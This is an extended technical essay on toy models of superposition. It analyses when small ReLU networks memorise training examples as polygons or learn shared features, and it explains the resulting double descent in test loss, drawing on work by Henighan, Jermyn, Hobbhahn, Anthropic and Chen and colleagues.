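A represented feature suffers interference from the roughly Ē other features in the same example. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference has a variance of about (v̄² + σ²)Ē/m. The bias has to suppress this noise in the readings of absent features, which outnumber the present ones by about n/Ē to one. The best bias is about √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations of the noise below zero, or 3.3 standard deviations in the main experiment. A bias that large also distorts the readings of the features that are present. As in the pentagon, longer arrows can compensate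 at one strength but not at all strengths, so the remaining error depends on σ². In the limit that Guo and colleagues study, it is

(2σ²Ē²/(nm)) ln(n/Ē)

per feature. This cost falls as the network gets wider, and it equals the cost of dropping a feature at a width of order Ē ln(n/Ē). The transition comes at twice the break-even width, because each additional represented feature also adds interference to all the others. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the constants cancel and the critical width is simply

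m* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē).

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the limiting formula gives a width of 265. The fully representing networks that Guo and colleagues plot for this case start at a width of 350, so the formula may be a little low at this size. It has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, in which recovering k active entries out of n requires on the order of k ln(n/k) measurements.

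This also explains why identical features need not get equal shares. In the ReLU output model, a very small share is nearly useless because interference obscures the feature, so the returns to a larger share increase at first and diminish only later. When there are too few dimensions to give every feature a useful share, the model does better if some features get one and the rest get nothing.

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss is roughly proportional to Ē, and extra width reduces it only slowly. Well above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference. It grows approximately with the square of Ē and falls as 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss.

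Real features are unlikely to be equally frequent. When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies moderately uneven, the narrow networks dropped the rarest features first. Networks then had to be wider to represent every feature, but the loss at a given width was lower because the common features got more room. When the frequencies were very uneven, the lengths of the arrows varied continuously instead of falling into two groups, so a sharp transition is not a general property of superposition. Guo and colleagues ran most settings only once, but the results hardly differed in several cases that they repeated with ten random seeds.

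### Ten thousand features in two dimensions

The critical width gives a rough prediction for the 2023 double-descent experiment. Henighan and colleagues used 10,000 features, each absent with probability 0.999, so about 10 were present in each example. Feature strengths ranged from 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 2, but the constants cancel in the same way. The critical width is therefore about 10 × ln(1,000), or roughly 70. The best-known networks in the experiment had only two hidden dimensions, so with plenty of data they should represent a few features and drop the rest.

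This estimate lies outside the limit in which the theory is exact, where Ē and m are both large but much smaller than n. Henighan and colleagues also rescaled every input to length 1 and used weight decay. We can use the theory to conclude that m = 2 is far too narrow to represent every feature, but not to predict how many features the network will represent. The limiting formula for that number, nm/m*, gives about 290, which would put neighbouring arrows little more than one degree apart in the plane. In two dimensions, the exact positions of the arrows matter more than their average overlap.

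With their largest datasets, Henighan and colleagues found five features in a pentagon, while the network largely ignored the other 9,995. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why such an arrangement can last. In the model with two hidden dimensions, when five, six, seven or eight features form a regular polygon and the remaining features have zero length and a negative bias, no small change to the network lowers the loss. The output for a dropped feature is always zero, even if its bias changes slightly, so training gets no signal to bring the feature back. This doesn't explain why the network kept five features rather than six, seven or eight.

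The five features had dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of ignored features, whose arrows are not quite zero in length. If each were a hundredth as long as a pentagon arrow and pointed in a random direction, together they would raise the denominator from 2.5 to about 3 and lower the dimensionality from 0.4 to about 0.33.

A network that represents only five features, arranged as a pentagon, captures very little of such data. Each feature occurs in one example out of a thousand, so only about 0.5% of new examples contain any of the five, and the network reconstructs almost nothing of the other 99.5%.

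## What does the same network store when it has few examples?

With a fixed training set, the ReLU output model is trained on the same examples at every step, so it can represent the examples themselves, which it can't do with unlimited data. Henighan and colleagues trained the network on sets of T examples, for many values of T, and found that it represented individual examples when the set was small. They call a direction that stands for one training example a *data-point feature*, and one that stands for a property shared by many examples a *generalising feature*.

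### The design of the experiment

Henighan and colleagues used the sparse data already described, with n = 10,000 and S = 0.999, so each example contained about ten features. The network had two hidden dimensions. Every input had length 1, meaning its squared entries add up to 1, and every feature counted equally in the loss, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1.

They chose this task to make the effect as extreme as possible. High sparsity makes it rare for two examples to share a feature, so most pairs of examples are at right angles. Because there are so many features, a typical example still contains more than one. If it contained only one, storing the example would be the same as storing the feature, and it would be meaningless to ask which the network does.

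The rescaling makes all the inputs the same length. Without it, the squared length of an input would average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and longer inputs would interfere more with the others. The lengths would even out without rescaling if each example contained many more features, but at this sparsity that would require inconveniently large vectors. Henighan and colleagues could also have used separate matrices to compress and reconstruct the input. They think that is closer to most real networks, but it would make the shapes described below slightly irregular.

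A network with two hidden dimensions is useful because everything it stores can be plotted, but such a narrow network is hard to train, and rare features make it harder. A small random batch of examples would contain hardly any of these features, so the direction of each training step would depend heavily on which examples were in the batch. Henighan and colleagues therefore used the whole training set at every step, for 50,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and then fell gradually to zero. In some experiments they also trained several networks from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions were much less sensitive to these training details.

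The networks were trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The weight decay was light, at 0.01. In the usual implementation, this would shrink a parameter by only about a fifth over the whole run if gradient updates didn't counteract it. Heavy weight decay would have suppressed the double descent being studied, as it does in regression.

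Chris Olah, a co-author, had predicted that a setup roughly like this one would show the effect, but producing it "required careful tuning of hyperparameters". So the experiment is evidence that a small network can store its data in this way, and weaker evidence that networks do so by default. But the result doesn't depend on one team's code. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, obtained qualitatively similar pictures in a replication that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper. Marius Hobbhahn also obtained qualitatively similar pictures in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, using 1,000 features and a sparsity of 0.99, which again gives about ten features per example. He confirmed that the learning-rate schedule matters.

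### A polygon made of examples

With unlimited data, the network's feature directions (the columns of W) formed a clean pentagon when plotted. With few examples, they form a messy scatter, but the hidden vectors hᵢ = Wxᵢ, one for each training example xᵢ, form a regular polygon. The polygon has T corners, where T is the number of training examples, so five examples make a pentagon and ten make a decagon.

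Both plots show the same matrix. Someone who looked only at the features, as interpretability researchers usually do, would conclude that the network had learned nothing orderly.

To measure how much room each example gets, Henighan and colleagues adapted the dimensionality of a feature by putting hidden vectors in place of feature directions:

D(xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all T training examples, including example i. In a regular polygon whose corners lie at distance r from the centre, each term of the sum is r² times the squared cosine of an angle. The squared cosines average one half over the polygon, so the denominator is r²T/2 and the dimensionality is 2/T, or m/T with m = 2. Five examples get 0.4 of a dimension each, thirty get 0.067 and a hundred get 0.02. The shares always add up to 2, so the examples together use both available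 dimensions.

For small training sets, the measured dimensionalities of the examples followed m/T, while those of the features stayed low. Occasionally the fit was imperfect, and the examples ended up on two circles of different sizes that training had not merged, with a wide gap where the examples switched from one circle to the other.

### Why any number of examples fit in a plane

With unlimited data, the same two dimensions held only five features. Yet Henighan and colleagues state that the network can store any number of examples in a plane, provided that the examples all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the computer works with unlimited precision. They leave the argument to a code notebook, but one can reconstruct it from the definition of the network. (The notebook's version may differ in detail.)

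1. No input has a negative entry. The dot product of two inputs is therefore a sum of terms that are all zero or positive, and it can be zero only if every term is. So two examples at right angles have no active feature in common, and each feature belongs to at most one example.
2. Place the hidden vectors at the corners of a regular polygon of radius r. If feature k has strength aₖ in example i, give it the arrow wₖ = aₖhᵢ. Features that occur in no example get an arrow of length zero. When example i comes in, its features contribute aₖ²hᵢ each. The squared strengths add up to 1, so the hidden vector is hᵢ, as required.
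3. The reading for feature k is then aₖr² when its own example comes in. For the two neighbouring examples it is aₖr²cos(2π/T), and for examples further round the circle it is lower still.
4. Set the bias of feature k to −aₖr²cos(2π/T). This exactly cancels the reading from the two neighbours. Every other example now gives a negative reading, which the ReLU replaces with zero.
5. For the feature's own example, what remains is aₖr²(1 − cos(2π/T)). The right answer is aₖ, so the network reconstructs the example perfectly if

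r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1.

Some radius satisfies this equation however large T is, so the training loss can always reach zero.

With five examples, r² is 1.447 and the cosine between neighbouring examples is 0.309. If a feature has strength 0.3 in its example, its reading there is 0.434, and adding the bias of −0.134 gives 0.3. Its reading on a neighbouring example is 0.134, which the bias reduces to zero.

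This is a pentagon with a radius of 1.2, and a feature with strength 1 would need a bias of −0.45. In the pentagon of features, the same bias distorted every feature present at less than full strength. A training example is a fixed list of numbers, so it always comes in at the same strength, and two examples never come in at once. The plane therefore has room for any number of examples.

Hobbhahn tested this in the simplest case, where each input is a single feature at full strength and so is at right angles to all the others. In his experiments, the network could store "a practically unbounded number of concepts", limited only by the training procedure and the precision of the computer's arithmetic. He counted an input as stored if the right feature had the highest output, which is easier than reconstructing the input exactly. In the simplest networks he trained, he could also read the list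 of stored examples directly from the weights, though small complications made this much harder.

*Alternative models of superposition* shows that fitting many features on the circle is comparatively easy. Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein trained a network with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU, using a loss based only on the output for one chosen feature in each example. The highest output was the correct one for 31 of the 100 features, even when other features were often present at low strength. When the chosen feature always occurred alone, it was fairly easy to get more than fifty right. Their critics replied that ignoring false readings on the other features makes the task unrealistically easy. That is a fair objection to the method as a model of superposition, and suppressing false readings is also the difficult part for the 2023 network. It needs a large radius to reduce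 the outputs for neighbouring examples to zero, although different directions are enough to tell those examples apart.

### The price in large weights

As the polygon gets more corners, neighbouring examples point in more nearly the same direction, and only longer vectors can keep their readings a full unit apart. The construction gives these values:

| Examples (T) | Share of a dimension | Radius r | Squared norm of the weights (T·r²) |
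|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 52 |
| 30 | 0.067 | 6.8 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 22.5 | 50,700 |

The last column is the sum of all the squared weights, which weight decay penalises. For large T the radius is about T/4.4, so this sum grows roughly as T³. Doubling the number of examples makes it about eight times as large.

The biases grow even faster. At T = 100, a feature's reading for its own example is about 507 times the feature's strength, and its bias has to subtract 506 times that strength. The right answer is the small difference between two large numbers, which is why unlimited precision was a condition. With 10,000 examples, r² would be about 5 million. 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so rounding errors would be about as large as the answer.

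Jermyn's measurements provide a check on the construction. He compared the overall size of the biases with that of the weights, measuring each as the square root of the sum of squares. The biases were smaller than the weights for the smallest datasets and larger for somewhat bigger ones. In the construction, the biases become larger than the weights at seven examples.

In a real network, the radius can't keep growing like this. Henighan and colleagues found that the hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples. The length of the training run may be part of the reason. AdamW changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rates over this schedule add up to 25, so no weight or bias can move much more than 25 from its starting value. A typical feature has a strength of about 0.3 in its example, so it needs a bias of about −13 at T = 30 but about −150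 at T = 100. By this estimate, exact storage is possible at 30 examples but far from possible at 100, even ignoring weight decay. The polygon lasts beyond the point where exact storage fails. In Henighan and colleagues' experiment, the examples stayed evenly spread up to several hundred, when the network could no longer have been reconstructing them perfectly.

### What the features look like from inside the polygon

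The construction also explains the scatter of features. Each feature's arrow points at the corner of the example that contained it, and its length depends on how strong the feature was in that example. Other exact solutions have only slightly different arrows, because an arrow that responds to one corner and no other must point to within 180/T degrees of that corner, or 6 degrees when there are thirty examples. So thirty examples with ten features each give about 300 arrows of different lengths, spread over thirty directions. You can tell from a feature's direction which example it came from, but not how the feature behaves in general.

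The dimensionalities of the features follow from the examples' shares. The features in an example split its share in proportion to their squared strengths. With five examples, each example gets 0.4 of a dimension, and its ten or so features get about 0.04 each.

Most features never occur in a small training set, so training should have little effect on their weights. Hobbhahn saw this in a related network with separate matrices for compression and reconstruction, where the unused features formed a small rectangle around the centre of the plot. The rectangle was the range from which the software had drawn the starting weights. When he drew them from a normal distribution instead, the rectangle became a disc.

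### How often examples overlap

The construction assumes that no two examples share a feature. For any one feature, the chance of being present in both of two examples is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. There are 10,000 features, so two examples share at least one about 1% of the time. In a training set of 100, an example therefore shares a feature with one other on average, and in a set of 1,000 with ten others. (In Hobbhahn's smaller version, two examples share a feature about 10% of the time, so the same crowding sets in with a tenth of the data.)

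Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a collection of informal notes, puts the limit of exact memorising at around 1,000 examples, on the grounds that smaller sets are "mutually orthogonal with high probability". That is true of any given pair of examples but not of the whole set. The chance that no two examples share a feature falls to about one half with twelve examples and about 1% with thirty.

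A few overlaps do little harm, because two examples that share one feature out of ten are still nearly at right angles. The network can store both exactly if they sit next to each other on the circle. A feature's reading is above zero only on one side of a straight line in the plane. If two examples share a feature, that line must separate their two corners from all the others, which is possible only if the corners are neighbours. But each corner has only two neighbours. With 100 examples, about eight will share features with three or more others, so usually no arrangement stores the whole set exactly.

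The figure of 1,000 is better understood as the dataset size at which overlaps between examples become too common to work around. At that size, each feature occurs once on average in the training set, so a feature present in one example also appears, on average, in one other. As the dataset grows further, both what the network stores and its test loss change.

### Does this deserve to be called memorising?

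The polygon construction fails on new inputs. A new input that shares features with only one stored example gets an output of zero unless its dot product with that example is above cos(2π/T). This threshold is 0.31 with five examples and 0.98 with thirty, while sharing a single feature gives a dot product of about 0.08 on average. The network therefore reproduces its training examples perfectly but outputs zero for practically every other input, giving a training loss of 0 and a test loss of about 1.

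Henighan and colleagues offer this as a "naive mechanistic theory" of overfitting, in which a network overfits when it uses data-point features instead of generalising features. They expect the theory to be too simple.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that the polygon is the less general of the two solutions. The training data can be described as having n sparse features, one for each entry of the input, or T sparse features, each a fixed pattern of entries that occurs in exactly one example. The experimenters know that the first description is correct because they wrote the program that generates the data, but the network is trained only on the examples, which fit both descriptions. When T is far below n, the second description explains the data equally well with far fewer features, so it is arguably the better hypothesis. Its features are mixtures of input entries,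 as are the features in any realistic problem. The second description carries nothing over from one example to the next, but with so few examples the first can hardly do so either, because the examples have almost nothing in common.

In a set of thirty examples, about 296 of the 10,000 features occur, and only about four of them occur in more than one example. Almost all of the features that occur therefore appear once, at one strength, alongside about nine others. Nothing in the data suggests that these ten or so features are separate and will later occur apart, so a learner could treat them as separate only if that assumption were built in beforehand.

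Olah replied that in this experiment the solution with generalising features has a lower test loss and is the only one that does better than chance. He agreed that the other description is very reasonable based on the training data alone when T is smaller than n, and that different data sources could look alike in small samples but call for different generalisations. He said it is a matter of intuition which of these sources better models natural data. His intuition is that language contains an enormous number of extremely rare features, such as particular people, restaurants or street intersections, and that many of them may appear less than once in ten million words or word fragments. Language datasets are not small, but they contain repeated passages, and he expects this repetition to make many examples behave as they would in a small dataset.

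For this data source, the test loss distinguishes memorising from generalising, though by a small margin when there are only two hidden dimensions. Five features out of 10,000 account for 0.05% of the squared length of the inputs, so reconstructing those five perfectly would lower the test loss by only 0.0005. But the test loss doesn't answer the objection about what the network could have learned from its training examples. Suppose a different source had thirty fixed patterns and produced one at random each time. It could have generated the same thirty training examples, and the same polygon would then have generalised perfectly. Whether a network has memorised its data therefore depends partly on where the data came from, and can't be determined from its weights alone.

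The word "memorising" still fits, provided it doesn't suggest that the network passed over a better available solution. One common test of memorisation compares a model's loss on an example with the loss it would have had without training on that example. For the polygon, the two losses are 0 and about 1, nearly the widest gap this task allows. With the source of thirty patterns, the gap would disappear once the training set contained each pattern several times, because removing one copy would leave the others.

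In language, some cases fall between memorising and generalising. A model that recites a Bible verse has stored one particular text, but the verse appears in many documents and will appear in new ones, so it is also a real property of the data. In the same discussion, Olah said that he uses "memorisation" neutrally for the reciting of long passages, since a good language model ought to be able to recite some texts.

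## Why does test error rise between memorising and generalising?

Henighan and colleagues found three regimes as they trained the two-dimensional network on more examples. With up to about 700 examples, the examples' hidden vectors were spread evenly around a circle. With about 5,000 or more, five features formed a pentagon. In between, no single example or feature had a noticeable share of a dimension, and they could not work out what the network was doing. Test loss peaked around this middle range, so adding examples first made the network worse on new data and then better. A correction in July 2023 changed the explanation of the middle range but not the measurements.

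### A peak of one per cent

The trained network's test loss peaked at about 1.01, roughly 1% higher than the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The loss is also close to 1 at either end of the curve, because neither a few memorised examples nor five features help much with new inputs. With two hidden dimensions, the curve therefore has almost no first descent. But as in other cases of double descent, more data makes the loss worse before making it better.

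The effect is so small that the choice of training examples could matter, since some random sets happen to contain fewer overlapping examples and are easier to memorise. When Henighan and colleagues drew four datasets of each size, trained a network on each and averaged the test losses, the average still had a clear bump.

The overall size of the weights and that of the biases both peaked at around 30 examples, fell rapidly in the middle range and levelled off once the pentagon appeared. The test loss peaked only at hundreds or thousands of examples. In linear regression, by contrast, the largest weights and the largest test error occur together, at the interpolation threshold.

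### How stored examples can harm new ones

A loss above 1 means that the network does worse than it would by outputting zero. The exact polygon construction suggests how this can happen. With 30 examples, the reading for a feature in its own example is about 46 times the feature's strength, and the bias subtracts about 45 times that strength. Suppose a new input gives a hidden vector that points at one corner of the polygon but is 10% longer than the stored ones. The bias then cancels too little of the reading, so the network outputs every feature of that stored example at about 5.6 times its proper strength, along with features of the neighbouring examples. The squares of these false outputs add up to about 74, whereas outputting zero would give a loss of 1. If one new input in 7,000 did this, the average test loss would rise from 1 to about 1.01.

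With only 30 stored examples, a new input should almost never produce a hidden vector as long as a stored one. On average, it shares features with 0.3 stored examples when there are 30, 10 when there are 1,000, and 50 when there are 5,000. Each shared feature pulls the hidden vector towards some stored example, and many pulls sometimes add up to a vector as long as a stored one. So large weights raise the test loss only when there are also enough stored examples for new inputs to overlap with. This would explain why the test loss peaks later than the weights do, but it is an inference from the ideal polygon, and the networks in the middle range were not ideal polygons.

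### An error without label noise

Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak in test error to compression. No linear map can compress 10,000 features into two numbers without loss, however sparse the features are, so some reconstruction error is unavoidable and acts as noise. The peak can't come from label noise, because the toy network's target is its own input.

*Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial on the peak in linear regression, also finds that random noise is not needed. Errors that even the best linear model makes on the training data can produce the peak instead. Replacing the labels with that model's predictions, which removes these errors, eliminated the peak on three real datasets and a synthetic one. The peak also requires directions that the training data barely cover and new inputs that vary along them.

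Compression does not always produce a peak either. Many other *autoencoders*, networks that reconstruct their own input, also compress but show no double descent. *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* (2023) describes a linear autoencoder of fixed size trained on datasets that ranged from fewer examples than input values to far more examples than parameters. Its test loss never had a second peak. Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, proved that with enough data, a linear autoencoder's test loss never rises as its narrowest layer widens.

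The best linear autoencoder projects each input onto a few directions, which never makes the vector longer. Its error on a new input can't exceed the error of outputting zero, so it doesn't produce false outputs like the polygon's. The toy network can produce such outputs because its large weights and biases cancel only on the inputs it was trained on.

Rahimi and colleagues found double descent in non-linear autoencoders, but only when they contaminated the training data heavily. In one demonstration, 90% of the training examples contained noise much stronger than the signal. When at most 20% of the examples were noisy, the double descent disappeared, because the networks near the threshold learned the signal instead of the noise. Their synthetic data lay in a low-dimensional subspace, so a network had a simple signal to learn. The 2023 experiment used sparse data, and a two-dimensional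 network can capture almost none of the signal in new inputs of this kind. Everything else acts like noise, which may be why this network shows double descent without added contamination.

*Double Descent Demystified* also rejects the distinction between data-point features and generalising features. A linear model depends on the table of dot products between its examples when it has more weights than examples, and on the table of dot products between its features when it has fewer. The two tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and solutions built from individual examples often generalise well. The objection holds for linear models, where a new input that partly resembles a stored example gets part of the stored response. In the polygon, the biases remove these partial responses, so data-point features hardly generalise there, though they can in other models.

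### More dimensions, more decay, more training

To test whether the bump was specific to very narrow networks, Henighan and colleagues varied both the number of examples T and the number of hidden dimensions m, training four networks for each combination and averaging their test losses. The resulting map has regions where more data raises the loss and regions where a larger network does. The bump therefore appears along both axes, as it does in the image networks and translation models of Nakkiran and colleagues.

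Two further experiments used m = 4, which trains much more reliably than m = 2. The first changed the weight decay from its usual value of 0.01. Less weight decay made the bump larger, and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it. Over a full training run, a decay of 0.01 would shrink an otherwise unused parameter by about a fifth, and a decay of 1.0 would shrink it practically to zero. With the higher decay, weights could stay large only if the training examples kept restoring them at every step. This fits the regression result that a penalty on large weights prevents the peak.

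The second experiment kept the weight decay at 0.01 and varied the length of training. Longer training made the bump in test error larger. Memorising requires large weights, which take many steps to build up, so a short run acts as mild regularisation.

Studies of large language models generally don't find double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests this may be because they use early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. The toy experiments didn't use either method.

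### Two replications, one much larger peak

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment with two hidden dimensions and found the same three regimes, but his numbers were quite different:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Features form a pentagon | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

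Jermyn ran his networks several times and got the same differences each time. As far as he could tell, he had followed the published description exactly. Henighan and colleagues replied that some training setting must differ between the two experiments, but they didn't know which. They were not very concerned, because for a toy problem they cared only whether the transition exists.

The replication supports the existence of the rise in test error, but the size of the rise differs greatly. One network is 1% worse than doing nothing and the other is 5,000 times worse, and the published description of the experiment doesn't determine which result a reader will get. Jermyn's biases were about three times as large at their peak as those in the replication. If his false outputs were larger in the same proportion, their squares would be about nine times as large, which accounts for only a small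 part of the gap. The rest would have to come from more new inputs triggering false outputs, or from some other difference.

Marius Hobbhahn tested whether the bump depends on this particular network. In his smaller version of the experiment, where each feature was ten times as common, the bump appeared at a tenth of the dataset size. He then tried two other small networks, chosen to resemble parts of a transformer:

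- **An MLP block.** This network had separate weights for its two layers and a ReLU between them. The test loss had a bump, and around the transition the hidden vectors formed a horseshoe. Hobbhahn explains the horseshoe as a circle that the bias has shifted, since a ReLU would cut off any part of the circle with negative values.
- **An output layer.** This network had to name the strongest feature in its input, and he trained it with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Cross-entropy measures how little probability a model gives to the right answer. The test loss again had a clear second peak, and the test accuracy was roughly its mirror image.

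Hobbhahn concluded that double descent is "a fairly regular phenomenon" that we should expect in many settings. His results show that it doesn't depend on the squared-error loss or on using the same weights twice. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of data, since all three networks learned from the same sort of sparse, artificial input.

### The correction of July 2023

The disorder in the middle range worried the Anthropic team because they believed that networks represent information as linear features in superposition, and they could find no such features in this tiny network. A real counterexample would have threatened their approach to interpreting large models.

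In follow-up work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained the network with a variety of learning rates and found solutions with a lower training loss than before. The disordered middle turned out to be an optimisation failure, in which training had stopped at poor solutions although better ones existed. They blamed the small number of hidden dimensions and expected such failures to be much less common in realistic networks.

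The better solutions were memorising ones, and they had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, a hundred times the dataset size at which the original networks had switched to features. Beyond that, the generalising solution had the lower loss.

Anthropic calls this a first-order phase transition, by analogy with the abrupt change from ice to water. Each of the two solutions has its own curve of training loss against dataset size, and the curves cross at about 500,000 examples. The solution with the lower loss changes abruptly at that point, which creates a kink in the curve of the lowest training loss.

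The memorising solution changes gradually before that point. Beyond about 1,000 examples, overlaps make exact memorising impossible, and the network begins to store clusters of correlated examples, grouped by the features they share. The note also mentions that the examples in these solutions form "triangles", but doesn't explain why.

A network with 30,000 parameters can do better by memorising even when it has hundreds of thousands of examples, because learning features lowers the loss very little. A perfect pentagon of typical features lowers it by only 0.0005. With 5,000 examples, the best five features may do a few times better than that on the training set, because some features happen to be unusually common in it. A network that stores just thirty of the 5,000 examples exactly and outputs zero for the rest does better still, with a training loss 30/5,000, or 0.006, below 1. This simple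 strategy stops beating the pentagon somewhere in the tens of thousands of examples, so the much later crossover presumably depends on the clusters, which let the network gain a little on many examples at once.

The correction also makes sense of Jermyn's observation that some of his networks in the middle range, including one trained on 10,000 examples, briefly learned generalising features and then lost them by the end of training. If the memorising solution had the lower training loss at that dataset size, further training should move the network towards it, even though this did not improve its performance on new data.

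### After the correction

After the correction, the middle regime no longer counts as a third way of representing data. The original networks did switch at 5,000 examples, but the best solution on the training set did not. Between 5,000 and about 500,000 examples, networks that represented features had missed a better way to fit their training data, which is part of why their features were useful on new inputs.

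The correction does not change the polygon of examples or the pentagon of features. The test-loss measurements are also still valid for the networks that Henighan, Jermyn and Hobbhahn trained. It is unclear whether the bump would still appear in networks that reach the lowest training loss, and if so, where it would be and how high. Anthropic's note reports only the training loss, and nobody appears to have published a new test-loss curve for well-optimised networks.

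If memorising continues to 500,000 examples with large weights, new inputs overlap with thousands of stored examples, and the bump could be wider and higher than the original one. But a direction that represents a cluster of examples with a shared feature is already close to a generalising feature. A new example with that feature would give a hidden vector near the cluster, and the network might reconstruct part of the example correctly, so the test loss could start to fall long before the crossover. Anthropic's informal note, which is meant to be read like preliminary results from a lab meeting, doesn't cover how well the clusters carry over to new data.

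The experiments with m = 4 are the best evidence that the bump is more than a training failure. These networks trained more reliably, and longer training made their bump larger. If the bump came only from unfinished training, longer training should have made it smaller. But reliable training doesn't guarantee the lowest possible training loss, and Henighan and colleagues did not publish a repeat of the learning-rate search for m = 4 with these results.

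### Why the preferred arrangement can change suddenly

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* analyses a simpler version of the network, for which one can calculate a change of arrangement with the amount of data. Chen and colleagues used two hidden dimensions and six features. Each example contains exactly one feature, so there are no distinctive combinations of features and no polygon of individual examples as an alternative to the polygon of features. The comparison is between a pentagon, which drops one feature, and a hexagon, which keeps all six.

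Chen and colleagues asked which arrangement a Bayesian learner would favour. Such a learner spreads probability over all possible parameter settings, giving more to those that fit the data well. An arrangement can therefore gain probability either by fitting well or by leaving many parameters free, so that a large range of settings fits about equally well.

The network has 18 parameters. A hexagon fixes 17 of them, since the whole figure can still rotate without changing the loss. A pentagon fixes only 14, because the dropped feature's bias can also take any negative value and its short arrow can vary within limits. The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures complexity. Here it is half the number of fixed parameters, which is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, though for some other arrangements it can't be found by simple counting. The pentagon's loss L is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is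 0.0482.

With n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the arrangement with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

nL + λ ln n + c,

where c is a roughly constant term that differs between arrangements. The advantage of the better fit grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. At 100 examples, the hexagon's advantage in fit is worth about 2.1 and its extra complexity costs about 6.9. At 1,000 examples, the figures are 20.6 and 10.4.

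With c and other details included, the theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues checked this by sampling from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets of each size. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. More data gave the difference in loss between the two arrangements more weight, while each arrangement's expected loss stayed the same.

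Ordinary training may not make the same switch. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, where Bayesian learning already favours the hexagon. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly when the network moved to a different arrangement. Most of the moves they list are between variants of a polygon with four features, and only one goes from four features to a pentagon. They never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. This move may have a small probability at each step, but the two arrangements can be far apart or separated by parameter settings with a higher loss, and a pentagon gives training no signal to restore the dropped feature.

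Anthropic met the same kind of obstacle in the middle range, where better solutions existed but training did not reach them. The switch between solutions has a different cause, though. Anthropic compared solutions by training loss alone, and the two curves cross because memorising gets harder as the number of examples grows. In the calculation by Chen and colleagues, the loss of each arrangement stays fixed and the balance between fit and complexity changes. If complexity counted in the 2023 network too, it might favour the pentagon well before 500,000 examples, because storing examples fixes far more parameters than storing five features does. The six-feature network can't be used to test this, because its data contain no individual examples worth memorising.

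## What decides whether an example is memorised or a shared feature is learned?

The toy networks switched from representing examples to representing features at 5,000 examples in the original experiment and at 20,000 in Adam Jermyn's replication. Henighan and colleagues suggested two explanations for where the switch happens, and Jermyn tested both.

The storage explanation is that the network switches from memorising examples to learning shared features when it can no longer fit the examples into its hidden space, for instance because weight decay keeps the weights too small. The recurrence explanation is that it switches when each feature has occurred several times in different combinations, so that training can separate it from the features that happened to appear with it.

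### About ten occurrences per feature

Jermyn first trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on datasets of increasing size. When a network begins to represent features, their largest dimensionality jumps, and this jump came at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay. This suggests that a limit on the weights doesn't cause the switch from memorising examples to learning features, because stronger weight decay should then have made the jump come at smaller datasets.

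This is good evidence that weight decay does not set the scale, but weaker evidence against the storage explanation as a whole. The learning-rate schedule also limits how large the weights can grow. If that limit is tighter, changing the weight decay would make no difference. Examples that share features are also hard to store together, whatever the weight decay.

The recurrence explanation predicts that rarer features need larger datasets. A feature occurs T(1 − S) times on average in T examples, so halving its frequency should double the dataset size at which the switch happens. Jermyn trained networks at very different sparsities and plotted the dimensionalities against T(1 − S) instead of T. The curves lined up, and the jump came at roughly ten occurrences per feature.

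At the original sparsity of 0.999, a feature occurs about ten times in 10,000 examples. The observed switches came at 5,000 and 20,000 examples, or about five and twenty occurrences, so the rule predicts little more than the order of magnitude. In Marius Hobbhahn's smaller version, features were ten times as common and the transition came at a tenth of the original dataset size, as the rule predicts.

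The curves did not line up as cleanly for networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn was also puzzled that the largest dimensionalities fell as the dataset grew beyond the switch. He called the evidence suggestive and thought more might be going on.

### Why ten?

Distinguishing a feature from those that appear with it should take far fewer than ten occurrences. In the original data, two examples that share one feature share a second only about 1% of the time, so comparing two examples is usually enough to isolate the shared feature. The network also has room for only five features, and it could learn the most common ones. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with 10,000 features, each feature occurs once on average, but about six occur six times or more by chance.

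At 1,000 examples, learning those features reduces the loss less than storing examples does. The total loss is T when the network always outputs zero, and storing one example exactly removes 1 from it. Each occurrence of a feature accounts for about 0.1 of an example's squared length, so learning a feature that occurs six times removes about 0.6. Five such features would remove about 3 from the total loss, while thirty stored examples would remove 30.

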